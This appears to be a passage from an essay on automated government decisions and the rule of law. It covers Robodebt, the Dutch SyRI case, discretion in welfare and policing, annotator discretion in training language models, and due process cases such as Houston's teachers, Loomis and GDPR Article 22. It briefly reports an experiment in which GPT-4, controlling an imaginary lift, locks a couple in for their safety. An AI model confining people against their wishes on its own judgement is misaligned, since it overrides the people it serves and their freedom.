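The mistake was therefore largest for people with irregular work, who are common among benefit recipients. Peter Whiteford points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The legal objection is that officials had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which a yearly average cannot establish, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

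Someone who claims a debt ordinarily has to prove it. Robodebt put the burden of proof on the welfare recipient, who might need payslips from a café that had closed. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year. The Royal Commission that later investigated it criticised the "sheer unreasonableness" of making people establish their earnings from up to five years earlier when nobody had warned them to expect it, in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia. A person who never answered the scheme's letter, perhaps because she had moved house, could end up with a debt.

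The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each, according to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

#### How the scheme survived

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation, but the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the advice. After public criticism, the Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. A review tribunal disagreed in numerous individual cases, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes, but the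 scheme continued. It ended only after the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government conceded a test case that Deanna Amato, a recipient, had brought in the Federal Court.

The government promised to cancel the debts and refund the money. In the 2021 class action, it also agreed to pay $112 million, including legal costs. The court declared that decisions based solely on averaging were invalid, and the judge called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". But he thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy, and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

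The Royal Commission's 2023 report made that charitable reading harder to sustain. It found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, and it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which concluded in 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

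The new evidence also reopened the class action. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* puts the total cost of the scheme to the government at more than $2.4 billion and the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, which works out at $3,800 each on average. The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Some claimants will wait until at least mid-2028 for their money.

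#### What the scheme broke

Robodebt met the requirement of generality, since it treated everyone's income in the same way. It did worst on the eighth requirement, because officials applied a formula that contradicted the statute. It also came close to demanding the impossible, because even accurate reporting of her income could not protect the student in the example. The demand for old payslips had the main fault of a retrospective law, because people learned which records they needed after they had thrown them away.

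Some theorists distinguish the rule of law from rule by law, in which a government uses law to control its citizens but does not let the law control the government. Robodebt resembled rule by law while it lasted. The department held recipients to the fortnightly reporting rules but ignored the system's fortnightly basis when it calculated their debts. The courts did enforce the law against the government, but more than four years after the scheme began.

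None of this required artificial intelligence. An official with a pocket calculator could have made the same mistake, though she could not have made it 433,000 times on her own.

#### Reforms so far

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when and how they use automated decisions, give them a clear path to review, and make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. A separate body would have the power to audit the systems. Publishing the averaging formula would probably have exposed Robodebt quickly, because people who had worked casual jobs would have recognised the flaw.

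The government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says agencies have carried out those on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Progress on automation has been slower. The government set aside more than $10 million to develop a legal framework for it and to revive an advisory council on administrative decisions, according to Brookes's *Robodebt ruins*. It consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 it chose the Attorney-General to lead work on the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

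Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would put both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation into law, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Bills from outside the government seldom pass without its support. Australia still had no general law of the kind the Royal Commission had recommended more than three years earlier.

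### SyRI

The Dutch government would not disclose how its System Risk Indication (SyRI) worked, so nobody outside the government could tell whether it was right. By contrast, anyone who knew Robodebt's formula could check it and see that it was wrong.

SyRI combined records of work, taxes, housing, benefits and other personal data from several public bodies, then flagged people as worth investigating for possible fraud. A flag did not cut off anyone's benefits, and officials were supposed to look into the case first. The government refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to avoid detection. It also had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had processed their data or flagged them.

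Civil rights groups and two citizens sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that a government may use new technology for it. But the claimants said SyRI could involve self-learning methods, the government denied it, and the court could not determine who was right without seeing the model. It also could not check whether the system produced biased results, a particular concern because the government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods. The court held that the legislation provided too little transparency and too few safeguards to make up for the secrecy.

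The court could rule against SyRI without finding that it had flagged anyone wrongly. This matters for learned models because a citizen who has to prove an error before she can see the criteria will usually lose. The judgment also undermines the common defence that a program only advises and a person decides, because an investigation is an intrusion even if it finds nothing.

The government's argument for secrecy has some merit, because a tax office that published exactly which returns it audits would help people who cheat. Fuller's requirement of publicity does not necessarily rule out such secrecy, since the rules that citizens must follow can be public while the methods of detection remain secret. A reasonable compromise is to let independent inspectors examine the model and to give a flagged person a chance to respond before the flag harms her. The court found that the Dutch legislation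 did not provide enough protection of this kind.

### Whether consistency is enough

Software could plausibly serve the rule of law better than people do, because human decisions can depend heavily on who makes them. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences between their cases are unlikely to explain such a gap, so an applicant's chances probably depended more on the judge than on the published rules.

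A program's decisions are not affected by fatigue or a dislike of someone's accent. A critical article in Just Security acknowledges that human decisions have long been called noisy, inconsistent and slow, and that many people favour automating large numbers of low-impact decisions. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues that AI has the best chance of helping to deliver the rule of law under a formal conception of it, close to Fuller's. If a program correctly applies a lawful and published rule, its consistency is a real benefit, and people who insist on a human decision-maker should acknowledge that they may be giving it up.

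Robodebt applied the same rule to everyone, dividing their annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly earnings. Careless clerks would have made some mistakes in recipients' favour and some against them, and a few would have refused to send obviously unreasonable demands. The program made the same kind of mistake every time. Because the rule was unlawful, applying it consistently meant that everyone it affected was treated unlawfully.

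Uniform mistakes are at least easier to undo. Once the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, it could identify the debts calculated that way and repay people in bulk. A similar correction is not possible for the asylum applicants who drew the harsh judge in Miami, because nobody knows which of them the other judge would have accepted.

Even treatment is harder to define when nobody can inspect the criteria for a decision. Treating like cases alike means giving the same treatment to cases that share the features that matter in law. A learned model may give different results to two claimants with the same income, savings and rent because they live in different postcodes. The model is consistent in that it always gives the same output for the same data, but it may still be doing something the law forbids. Language models that sample their words lack even this consistency, since they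 can give different outputs for the same data.

A city could test its model by changing one fact at a time, such as the postcode, and seeing whether the result changes. Such tests can reveal unlawful differences in treatment that would be very hard to find in a human official's decisions. But the tester needs access to the model and has to think of the right fact to change.

### Perfect enforcement

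Even a lawful and public rule may become worse if a program enforces it against every breach. Yet Fuller's eighth requirement seems to favour perfect enforcement, because every ignored breach is a difference between the announced rule and how people are treated. Lax enforcement also gives officials a dangerous power, because if most drivers exceed the speed limit, the police always have a legal reason to stop whichever drivers they dislike.

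Legislators usually write rules and set penalties on the assumption that most breaches will go unpunished. Suppose speeding carries a fine of £100 and the police catch one offence in 200. The average fine per offence is then 50 pence. A device in every car that reported every offence would raise it to £100 without any vote in parliament. When enforcement changes, someone has to reconsider the penalty. Parliament could cut the fine, and research on deterrence suggests that a small but certain penalty might work well.

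Rules also fail to anticipate some cases. Ancient Greek writers accepted that general laws would sometimes produce injustice and that judges would then need to depart from them, though as rarely as possible. If a camera catches a driver who edged through a red light to let an ambulance by, she can explain herself to the police or a magistrate, who may excuse her. If the car's software stops her at the line, she cannot let the ambulance by, and a later hearing would come too late to help the patient.

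Prevention therefore restricts freedom more than detection does. It can also hide a bad law. People often discover that a rule is unjust or invalid because someone breaks it, faces a penalty and fights the case. If a program makes the breach impossible, there is no defendant, and perhaps no one with enough at stake to challenge the rule.

These objections have less force where exceptions are rare and mistakes are easy to correct. Many countries have employers deduct income tax before paying wages, which makes evasion difficult for most employees, and few people think this removes a valuable freedom. The objections are stronger when an automatic refusal of housing benefit leaves a family homeless while they contest the decision, in circumstances the rule's drafters did not foresee. Someone then needs the authority to override the program, which brings back some of the variation in human decisions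 that the program removed.

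## Discretion and the means of checking it

An official who can override a program in an unusual case has discretion, the room to choose among options the rules leave open. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, because it exists only inside a ring of restrictions. The word covers very different amounts of freedom, and the amount affects how others can check the person or program that has it.

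### Weak and strong discretion

Dworkin used the example of a sergeant choosing men for a patrol. If the lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men, the sergeant has discretion in a weak sense. The order sets a standard, but he needs judgement to apply it, since a man with one year of combat may or may not count as more experienced than a man with ten years in barracks. If the lieutenant tells him to take any five men, he has discretion in the strong sense, because the order sets no standard for his choice. Others can still criticise the choice as stupid or spiteful, but not as disobedient. Dworkin also mentioned a second weak sense, in which nobody can reverse an official's decision, such as an umpire's call.

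Dworkin rejected the view that judges have strong discretion when the legal rules run out, because he thought legal principles still bind them. *Dworkin as Quixote* replies that most of his opponents had claimed only weak discretion for judges, and so already agreed with him. Whoever was right about judges, a reviewer can correct a mistake in the exercise of weak discretion by going back to the standard, which is impossible with strong discretion because there is no standard.

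Better drafting cannot remove all discretion. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers roller skates. A definition of "vehicle" would settle that case but raise others, because the definition would also use general words and people keep inventing things to ride.

Legislators also write rules more broadly than they intend them to be enforced. Remington gives the example of American gambling laws in *Discretionary Justice* (1969), a review of Kenneth Culp Davis's book of the same name. Legislatures made these laws broad enough to cover a game among friends so that commercial gamblers could not find a loophole, but expected the police to leave the friends alone. In Madison, Wisconsin, the police chief said in 1961 that his officers would enforce the children's curfew only against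 those who seemed to have no legitimate reason to be out. A local newspaper called this "the road to anarchy". When the city council later closed the parks at night and the chief asked whether to enforce that rule literally, council members told him to use "common sense".

### Confining, structuring and checking

Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, wanted to keep some discretion. He thought each kind of decision has a best point between a fixed rule and complete freedom, and he proposed three remedies for discretion that goes beyond that point.

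Confining discretion means narrowing the power itself. The Madison council could have rewritten the curfew so that it never applied to a child walking home from work. Structuring means controlling how officials use the power that remains, through published criteria, open policies and reasons for decisions. Davis particularly favoured administrative rule-making, in which an agency drafts a policy, publishes it and hears objections before applying it. Checking means someone else reviews the decision, either a superior or a court. Davis thought lawyers relied too heavily on courts, because most decisions by police, welfare offices and parole boards never reach one.

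Madison is an example of what happens without these remedies. In spring 1969 the police let students hold a street dance on Gilman Street, and some weeks later they tried to prevent one on West Mifflin Street. Three days of rioting followed. Officials said the first dance had been allowed because of a shortage of officers, but students knew that the city had closed streets in richer areas for sledding and soap box derbies. Remington could not find out whether the inspector on the scene, the chief or the mayor had decided to stop the second dance, or whether anyone had really decided. He concedes that nobody can identify the exact cause of the riot, but if the city had had an open policy on street closures, the students could at least have challenged it.

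Remington disagrees with Davis about how far to confine police discretion. Davis called it illegal for Chicago's police to decline to enforce the jaywalking law, and wanted legislatures to answer the major questions clearly themselves. Remington replies that legislatures have considered doing so and prefer to leave some of the choice to the police.

All three remedies can apply to a program. A city could confine its housing benefit software by letting it approve claims but never refuse them. It could structure the software's decisions by publishing the criteria and thresholds, at least if the rules are hand-written. It could check the results by having an experienced official decide a random sample of claims independently. But the official needs a standard too. If the city has never said what it means by a "reasonable" rent, and her decision differs from the software's, the comparison can't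 show which is right.

### Unreasonable and rigid decisions

Courts check officials' discretion without making the decisions themselves. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that a judge reviewing an official decision asks whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision was within the official's legal powers, and whether it fell outside the range of reasonable responses, but not usually whether it was the best decision.

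The last test comes from a 1947 case about a cinema. The town of Wednesbury allowed it to open on Sundays only if it kept out children under 15, and the cinema's owners lost their challenge because a reasonable council could have imposed that condition. The judge, Lord Greene, said that dismissing a teacher for having red hair, for example, would fail the test.

A judge can apply this test to a machine's output without understanding the machine, since dismissing someone for her hair colour is equally unreasonable whether a person or a machine does it. But the test is of little use if nobody can tell that hair colour was the reason, because the judge then sees only a dismissal, and a reasonable employer might also have dismissed her. The test can also miss the effects of scale. Suppose a reasonable official could recover an overpayment at anything from £10 to £50 a week, and a program always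 takes £50. Two hundred officials would probably have chosen a variety of amounts, so the program has made the system harsher without making a single unreasonable decision. A claimant would have to challenge the £50 setting itself, and she would first have to find out about it.

The other limit is that an official who has discretion must actually use it, and acts unlawfully by following a policy so rigidly that the individual case makes no difference. Lawyers call this fettering a discretion. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade* (1970), a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders and applied for government investment grants. The Board had a policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25 each, and the cylinders cost about £20. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. An authority may have a firm policy as long as it is willing to listen to someone with something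 new to say. The court also thought it right to publish such a policy, because this saves people from making hopeless applications.

Ordinary software handles unanticipated information badly. A benefits program ignores any fact that has no input field, such as a tenant's reason for fleeing her last home. According to Capsticks' *Discretion restated*, the Court of Appeal has held that a decision-maker must be willing to consider any factor, and that insisting on one particular application form can itself be too rigid. On this reasoning, accepting applications only through an online form looks open to legal challenge. A language model could at least process the tenant's letter, but it would still need permission to depart from the policy and a reliable way of recognising when it should.

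Sales suggests that where a statute gives a person discretion, it may be unlawful to use an automated system without that person's oversight. He considers it safer to use the system as an aid, for example to flag cases for closer attention. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must have considered the relevant data. An official should also ask beforehand whether the statute allows a machine to make the decision, since a power to delegate to a human colleague may not extend to software. But Sales also expects programs to help officials apply policies consistently, which English law increasingly values.

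### From the caseworker to the designer

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is about public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. They have too many cases for the time available, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines in effect become the government's policy. A legislature may promise help to everyone in need, but if caseworkers routinely put off complicated claims, the people who make those claims get less help.

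Computers took much of this work away from caseworkers well before language models existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes this shift in large Dutch agencies, such as those handling student grants and traffic fines. At first, officials decided each case. Later, they entered the facts on a screen that guided them through the decision. Eventually, the computer handled most cases without them, and system analysts and software designers became the key people.

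The discretion moved to the designers. A caseworker deciding whether a £900 rent is reasonable uses weak discretion on one tenant, with the papers in front of her. A programmer who writes a limit of £850 into the software answers the same question for every tenant in the city, possibly without considering any particular tenant. Robodebt's averaging formula was a choice of this kind, and no caseworker had to make it again for each recipient.

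Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had almost perfected the implementation of the law, but they asked who would check the designers' discretion and how difficult cases would get fair treatment. Davis's remedies suit designers rather well. The £850 limit already works as a rule, so the city could publish it and invite objections, as it would with any other rule. Publishing the limit is easier than discovering the unwritten habits of two hundred caseworkers.

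Front-line officials sometimes keep their discretion after software is introduced. *Automation and discretion* (De Boer and Raaphorst, 2023) combined survey answers and factual data from 549 Dutch inspectors. It found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had and was associated with a change in how they enforced the rules, but the reduced discretion did not explain the change in enforcement. The theory that software changes officials' conduct simply by taking away their choices is therefore too simple, at least for officials who still visit businesses in person.

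### Discretion in the training of language models

With a learned model, part of the discretion lies with people the public never meets. Developers show annotators, which can be people or other programs, a user's question and two possible responses, and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, a program that scores responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the annotators' freedom in making these choices "alignment discretion".

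In their example, a user feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. Three principles bear on the answer: be accurate, refer people to experts, and reduce the patient's anxiety. Among the possible responses are these:

- The user should see a doctor now, because the cause may be depression, diabetes or even a brain tumour.
- The user should see a doctor, who will surely make things better quickly.
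- The user is certainly healthy and should relax and get enough sleep.

The first two responses both refer the user to a doctor, so the referral principle can't decide between them. The first is more accurate, since nobody can promise a quick recovery, and the second is more reassuring. An annotator has to rank one principle above the other, but she records only which response she preferred. An annotator following the referral principle would choose the second response over the third, while one who cares most about reassurance might choose the third. All three principles are sensible, and the model's advice to a worried person depends on how they are ranked.

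#### How the measurement works

Buyl and colleagues take each pair of responses and ask, for every principle separately, which response follows it better. A principle can favour one response, favour the other or be silent. The answers put each pair into one of three groups:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different responses.
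- Indifference: every principle is silent.

In a consensus pair the principles settle the matter, so an annotator who picks the other response has departed from all of them that apply. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness and measure how often it happens:

$$\text{arbitrariness} = \frac{\text{consensus pairs in which the annotator prefers the other response}}{\text{consensus pairs in which the annotator has a preference}}$$

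Conflicts reveal priorities. For any two principles, $c$ and $c'$, the researchers count how often the annotator sides with each when they disagree. They then give every principle a weight $w$, much as chess ratings turn the results of games into a number for each player. The weights are those that best predict the annotator's choices through the formula

$$P(\text{annotator sides with } c \text{ over } c') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_c-w_{c'})}}$$

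If the weights are equal, each principle wins half the time. If $c$ is ahead by 1, it wins about 73% of the time.

Finally, the researchers rank the principles by weight for each of two annotators and compare the rankings. The discrepancy is the share of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings and 100% for reversed ones. Two unrelated rankings would average 50%, a useful benchmark for the results.

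#### What they found

The study used two public datasets of human preferences about safety: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with 2,354 pairs for evaluation, and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. The 21 principles came from an Anthropic project that asked members of the public what rules a chatbot should follow. The principles include "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech". The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge which response in each pair better fit each principle.

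The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. The table shows the main results as percentages. Discrepancy is measured against the human annotators' general preferences.

| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy, HH | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9 | 14.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 15.9 |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 16.1 |
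| Llama-3 8B after training | 67.3 | 50.3 | 71.2 | 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B after training | 9.1 | 60.1 | 43.9 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 0.9 | 35.1 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3 | 6.9 | 36.6 | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 52.8 | 16.1 |

Newer models have superseded all the language models in the table, so the numbers are no guide to current products. The more lasting result is that the reward models learned the human annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama-3's discrepancy on the HH dataset was 69.0% before this training and 71.2% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. Its priorities were further from the annotators' than a random ranking would be on average. A developer who checked only the reward model would have missed the language model's discrepancy.

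GPT-4o's near-perfect score for arbitrariness means very little because, as Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o also decided what the consensus was. The same problem affects the human score, because the consensus that people departed from in 28.9% of cases was GPT-4o's reading of 21 principles that nobody had given them. Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was harmful. In Dworkin's terms, they had something close to strong discretion, but the study scores them as though they had weak discretion. Some of the "arbitrary" choices were presumably careless, but others may have followed good reasons that were not among the 21 principles.

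One of the study's legal criticisms also goes too far. Buyl and colleagues call it a flagrant problem that freedom of expression, a fundamental right, ranked below operational guidelines such as being helpful. But the principle they tested tells an AI system not to censor even potentially harmful or offensive content. An annotator looking for the less harmful response will often reject that principle, even if they believe in free speech.

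Longer lists of principles would not solve the problem. Buyl and colleagues expect that more principles would leave fewer pairs uncovered but create more conflicts, while narrower principles would reduce conflicts but leave more pairs uncovered. Drafters of statutes face much the same choice.

### Reading written principles as statutes

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses written principles directly in training. A model criticises and revises its own responses using a principle picked at random from a list, and a model later judges which of two responses better follows such a principle. In both steps, a model has to interpret the principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of interpretation with an example in which GPT-4 controls an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws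 of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, then later released them because further confinement might do more harm than good.

Lawyers have long experience of rules with more than one plausible reading. An American court can refuse to apply a provision when no reasonable person could endorse the result. It can also decline to apply either of two provisions that contradict each other, and it can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone. Judges also follow general approaches to interpretation, such as textualism, which looks to the ordinary meaning of the words, and purposivism, which looks to the purpose of the rule. A model told to "minimise harm" might count only physical injury in one case and include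 hurt feelings in the next. Instructing it to follow one approach to interpretation should make such inconsistencies less frequent.

He and colleagues tested two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The first is to rewrite an ambiguous rule until interpreters disagree about it less, much as an agency clarifies a vague statute through regulations. The second is to leave the rule unchanged and add instructions on how to interpret it. Both significantly reduced disagreement across a panel of interpreters, as measured by entropy, which is zero when all of them agree and highest when they split evenly. For a yes-or-no question, a five-to-five split has an entropy of 1 bit and a nine-to-one split about 0.47.

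This is useful progress on consistency, but consistency is only part of good interpretation. Interpreters can agree on a bad reading, and a rule that leaves less room for disagreement may also allow fewer exceptions. He and colleagues accept that broad standards can be better for an uncertain future, but they argue that such standards are safe only where institutions guard against misreading, and that AI training has no comparable institutions.

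### Whether the comparison with judges holds

Both papers compare alignment with judging. Annotators, like judges, have to apply general principles to situations nobody foresaw and weigh principles against each other. But judges work under three constraints that are mostly missing from model training.

Judges usually give reasons for their decisions, but an annotator who clicks on the second health response leaves no record of whether she valued reassurance or preferred the shorter answer. Buyl and colleagues can infer her priorities from many such clicks, but the inferred priorities are statistical patterns and may not have been her reasons in any particular case. A developer could ask annotators to write down their reasons, though this would take more time.

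Precedent also constrains judges, who have to follow earlier rulings or explain why a case is different. Training carries past judgements forward by changing the model's weights, but nobody can cite one of those judgements, distinguish it from the present case or overrule it. Constitutional AI also keeps no record of why its drafters chose a principle, whereas a court can often consult the debates behind a statute.

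A higher court can correct a judge, usually before the same mistake has harmed many other people. No one can appeal against an annotator's choice, and once a developer releases a model, the way the model applies a principle can affect millions of conversations at once. The developer can retrain the model, but the developer also wrote the principles, chose the annotators and decides which complaints to act on, so retraining is closer to a legislature reviewing its own work than to an appeal.

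Models are easier to check than judges in one respect, because they can be tested in a way no judge would accept. Changing one fact at a time, as a city might do with its benefits model, can reveal a model's priorities before it decides anything that matters.

Annotators resemble Lipsky's caseworkers more than judges, although Buyl and colleagues compare current practice to a "kangaroo court". They make many small decisions that outsiders rarely see, and together those decisions become the policy. Davis's remedies were meant for this kind of work. A developer could confine annotators' discretion by asking narrower questions, such as which response gives more accurate medical information. It could structure that discretion by publishing an order of priority for the principles that conflict most often. It could check the results by sending each departure from a consensus to a second person,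 who might find that the annotator was careless or that the list is missing a principle.

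## Reasons, appeal and human review

When a computer refuses someone's benefit claim, that person usually wants a human to review it. Courts have long required officials to treat people fairly in such cases, which American lawyers call due process and English lawyers call natural justice. Waldron's list includes an impartial tribunal, a hearing, reasons and an appeal, but the person affected also needs notice of the case against her. These protections depend on one another. A student who receives a demand for $3,250 cannot answer it properly unless she knows that it is based on averaged earnings, and an appeal helps her little if the appeal body sees only the same average.

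Courts require more procedure when more is at stake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because a recipient may have nothing to live on while waiting for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which concerned disability benefits, the court set out a general test. Judges weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Under this test, decisions by an accurate program seem to need less procedure than decisions by an erratic official. But someone first has to establish that the program is accurate, and a claimant usually has evidence only about her own case.

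### The Houston teachers

From 2010, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program licensed from the software company SAS. The program compared the test score growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It turned the difference into an index and put the teacher in one of five bands, from "well above" to "well below" average. The district first used the scores to award bonuses, and later to decide whom to dismiss. In 2011, it cited low scores when it refused to renew more than 200 contracts.

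SAS kept the EVAAS algorithm secret even from the district, so nobody in Houston could recalculate a teacher's score. The district also could not promptly correct a mistake, because a new analysis might change every other teacher's score. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) a federal judge decided that the due process claim could go to trial. He relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court held that air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests should have had a chance to test the samples themselves. A general description of how EVAAS worked did not give teachers an equivalent chance, because they could not use it to find errors in their own scores.

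The judge did not think SAS had to publish its program. He wrote that if a policy depends on a trade secret and violates constitutional rights, the remedy is to overturn the policy without disclosing the secret.

The case was a narrower victory over secret algorithms than people sometimes suggest. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The judge rejected the union's other claims, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". A district could therefore dismiss teachers over a poor measure if they could check it. The remaining claim also depended on the teachers' contracts, which gave them a legal interest in their jobs that an unsuccessful applicant would not have.

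Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, thinks agencies can usually give adequate reasons for an automated decision by explaining what the system is for and showing that it works as designed. A food inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm does not have to explain how her thermometer works. This is a fair point about complexity, but the company can check her reading with its own thermometer, while a Houston teacher had nothing to compare her score with.

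### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin's Supreme Court had heard a case about a secret score a year earlier. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

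In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS scores because the company would not reveal how it weighted the answers. The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check the answers and records that went into the program, and the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the court barred judges in future cases from relying on COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret and that some studies have questioned whether the scores overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

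A judge who reads such a warning learns that the score may be too high, but not by how much or for whom, so it is hard to know what she should do with it. The court also left open how anyone would detect a judge who gave the score too much weight, since judges can always say they would have reached the same result without it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

In both cases, the result depended partly on how much the human decision-maker relied on the score, a question that is also central to European law.

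### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

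Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, a company could try to avoid it by having an employee press a button to approve each one. European regulators have said since 2018 that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam held that Uber had used automated decisions to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud, because its staff's role was little more than symbolic.

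Companies can also avoid giving reasons by splitting a decision between them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold a bank a score for a woman, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but not the weights. It said that the bank had made the decision. The bank could hardly explain a score it had bought. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under a similar rule, a Houston teacher could have asked SAS directly for an explanation. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, so a company that uses a score as one factor among several can still argue that the rule does not apply.

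In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that the company might satisfy the requirement by saying how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell her that two more years at the same address would have got her the contract. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

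An explanation of this kind would help a person find an error in her record, and it would often reveal a strange criterion. But she could not tell from it whether the criterion reliably predicts who pays their phone bill.

### The British and European reforms

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten it. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed organisations to make significant decisions about people using software alone. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. People keep the right to be told about the decision, to respond, to contest it and to have a human intervene. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder for organisations to avoid the rules by having an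 employee simply approve the software's output.

This relaxes the conditions for using software more than it weakens the remedies afterwards. Under the old law, an organisation could automate the decision only if an exception applied, whatever the person did, whereas most of the protection now starts when the person complains.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would present the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also establish that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then automate loan decisions without showing that its staff could not handle them. The right to human intervention and most of what the court said in *SCHUFA* would remain.

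### The duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act

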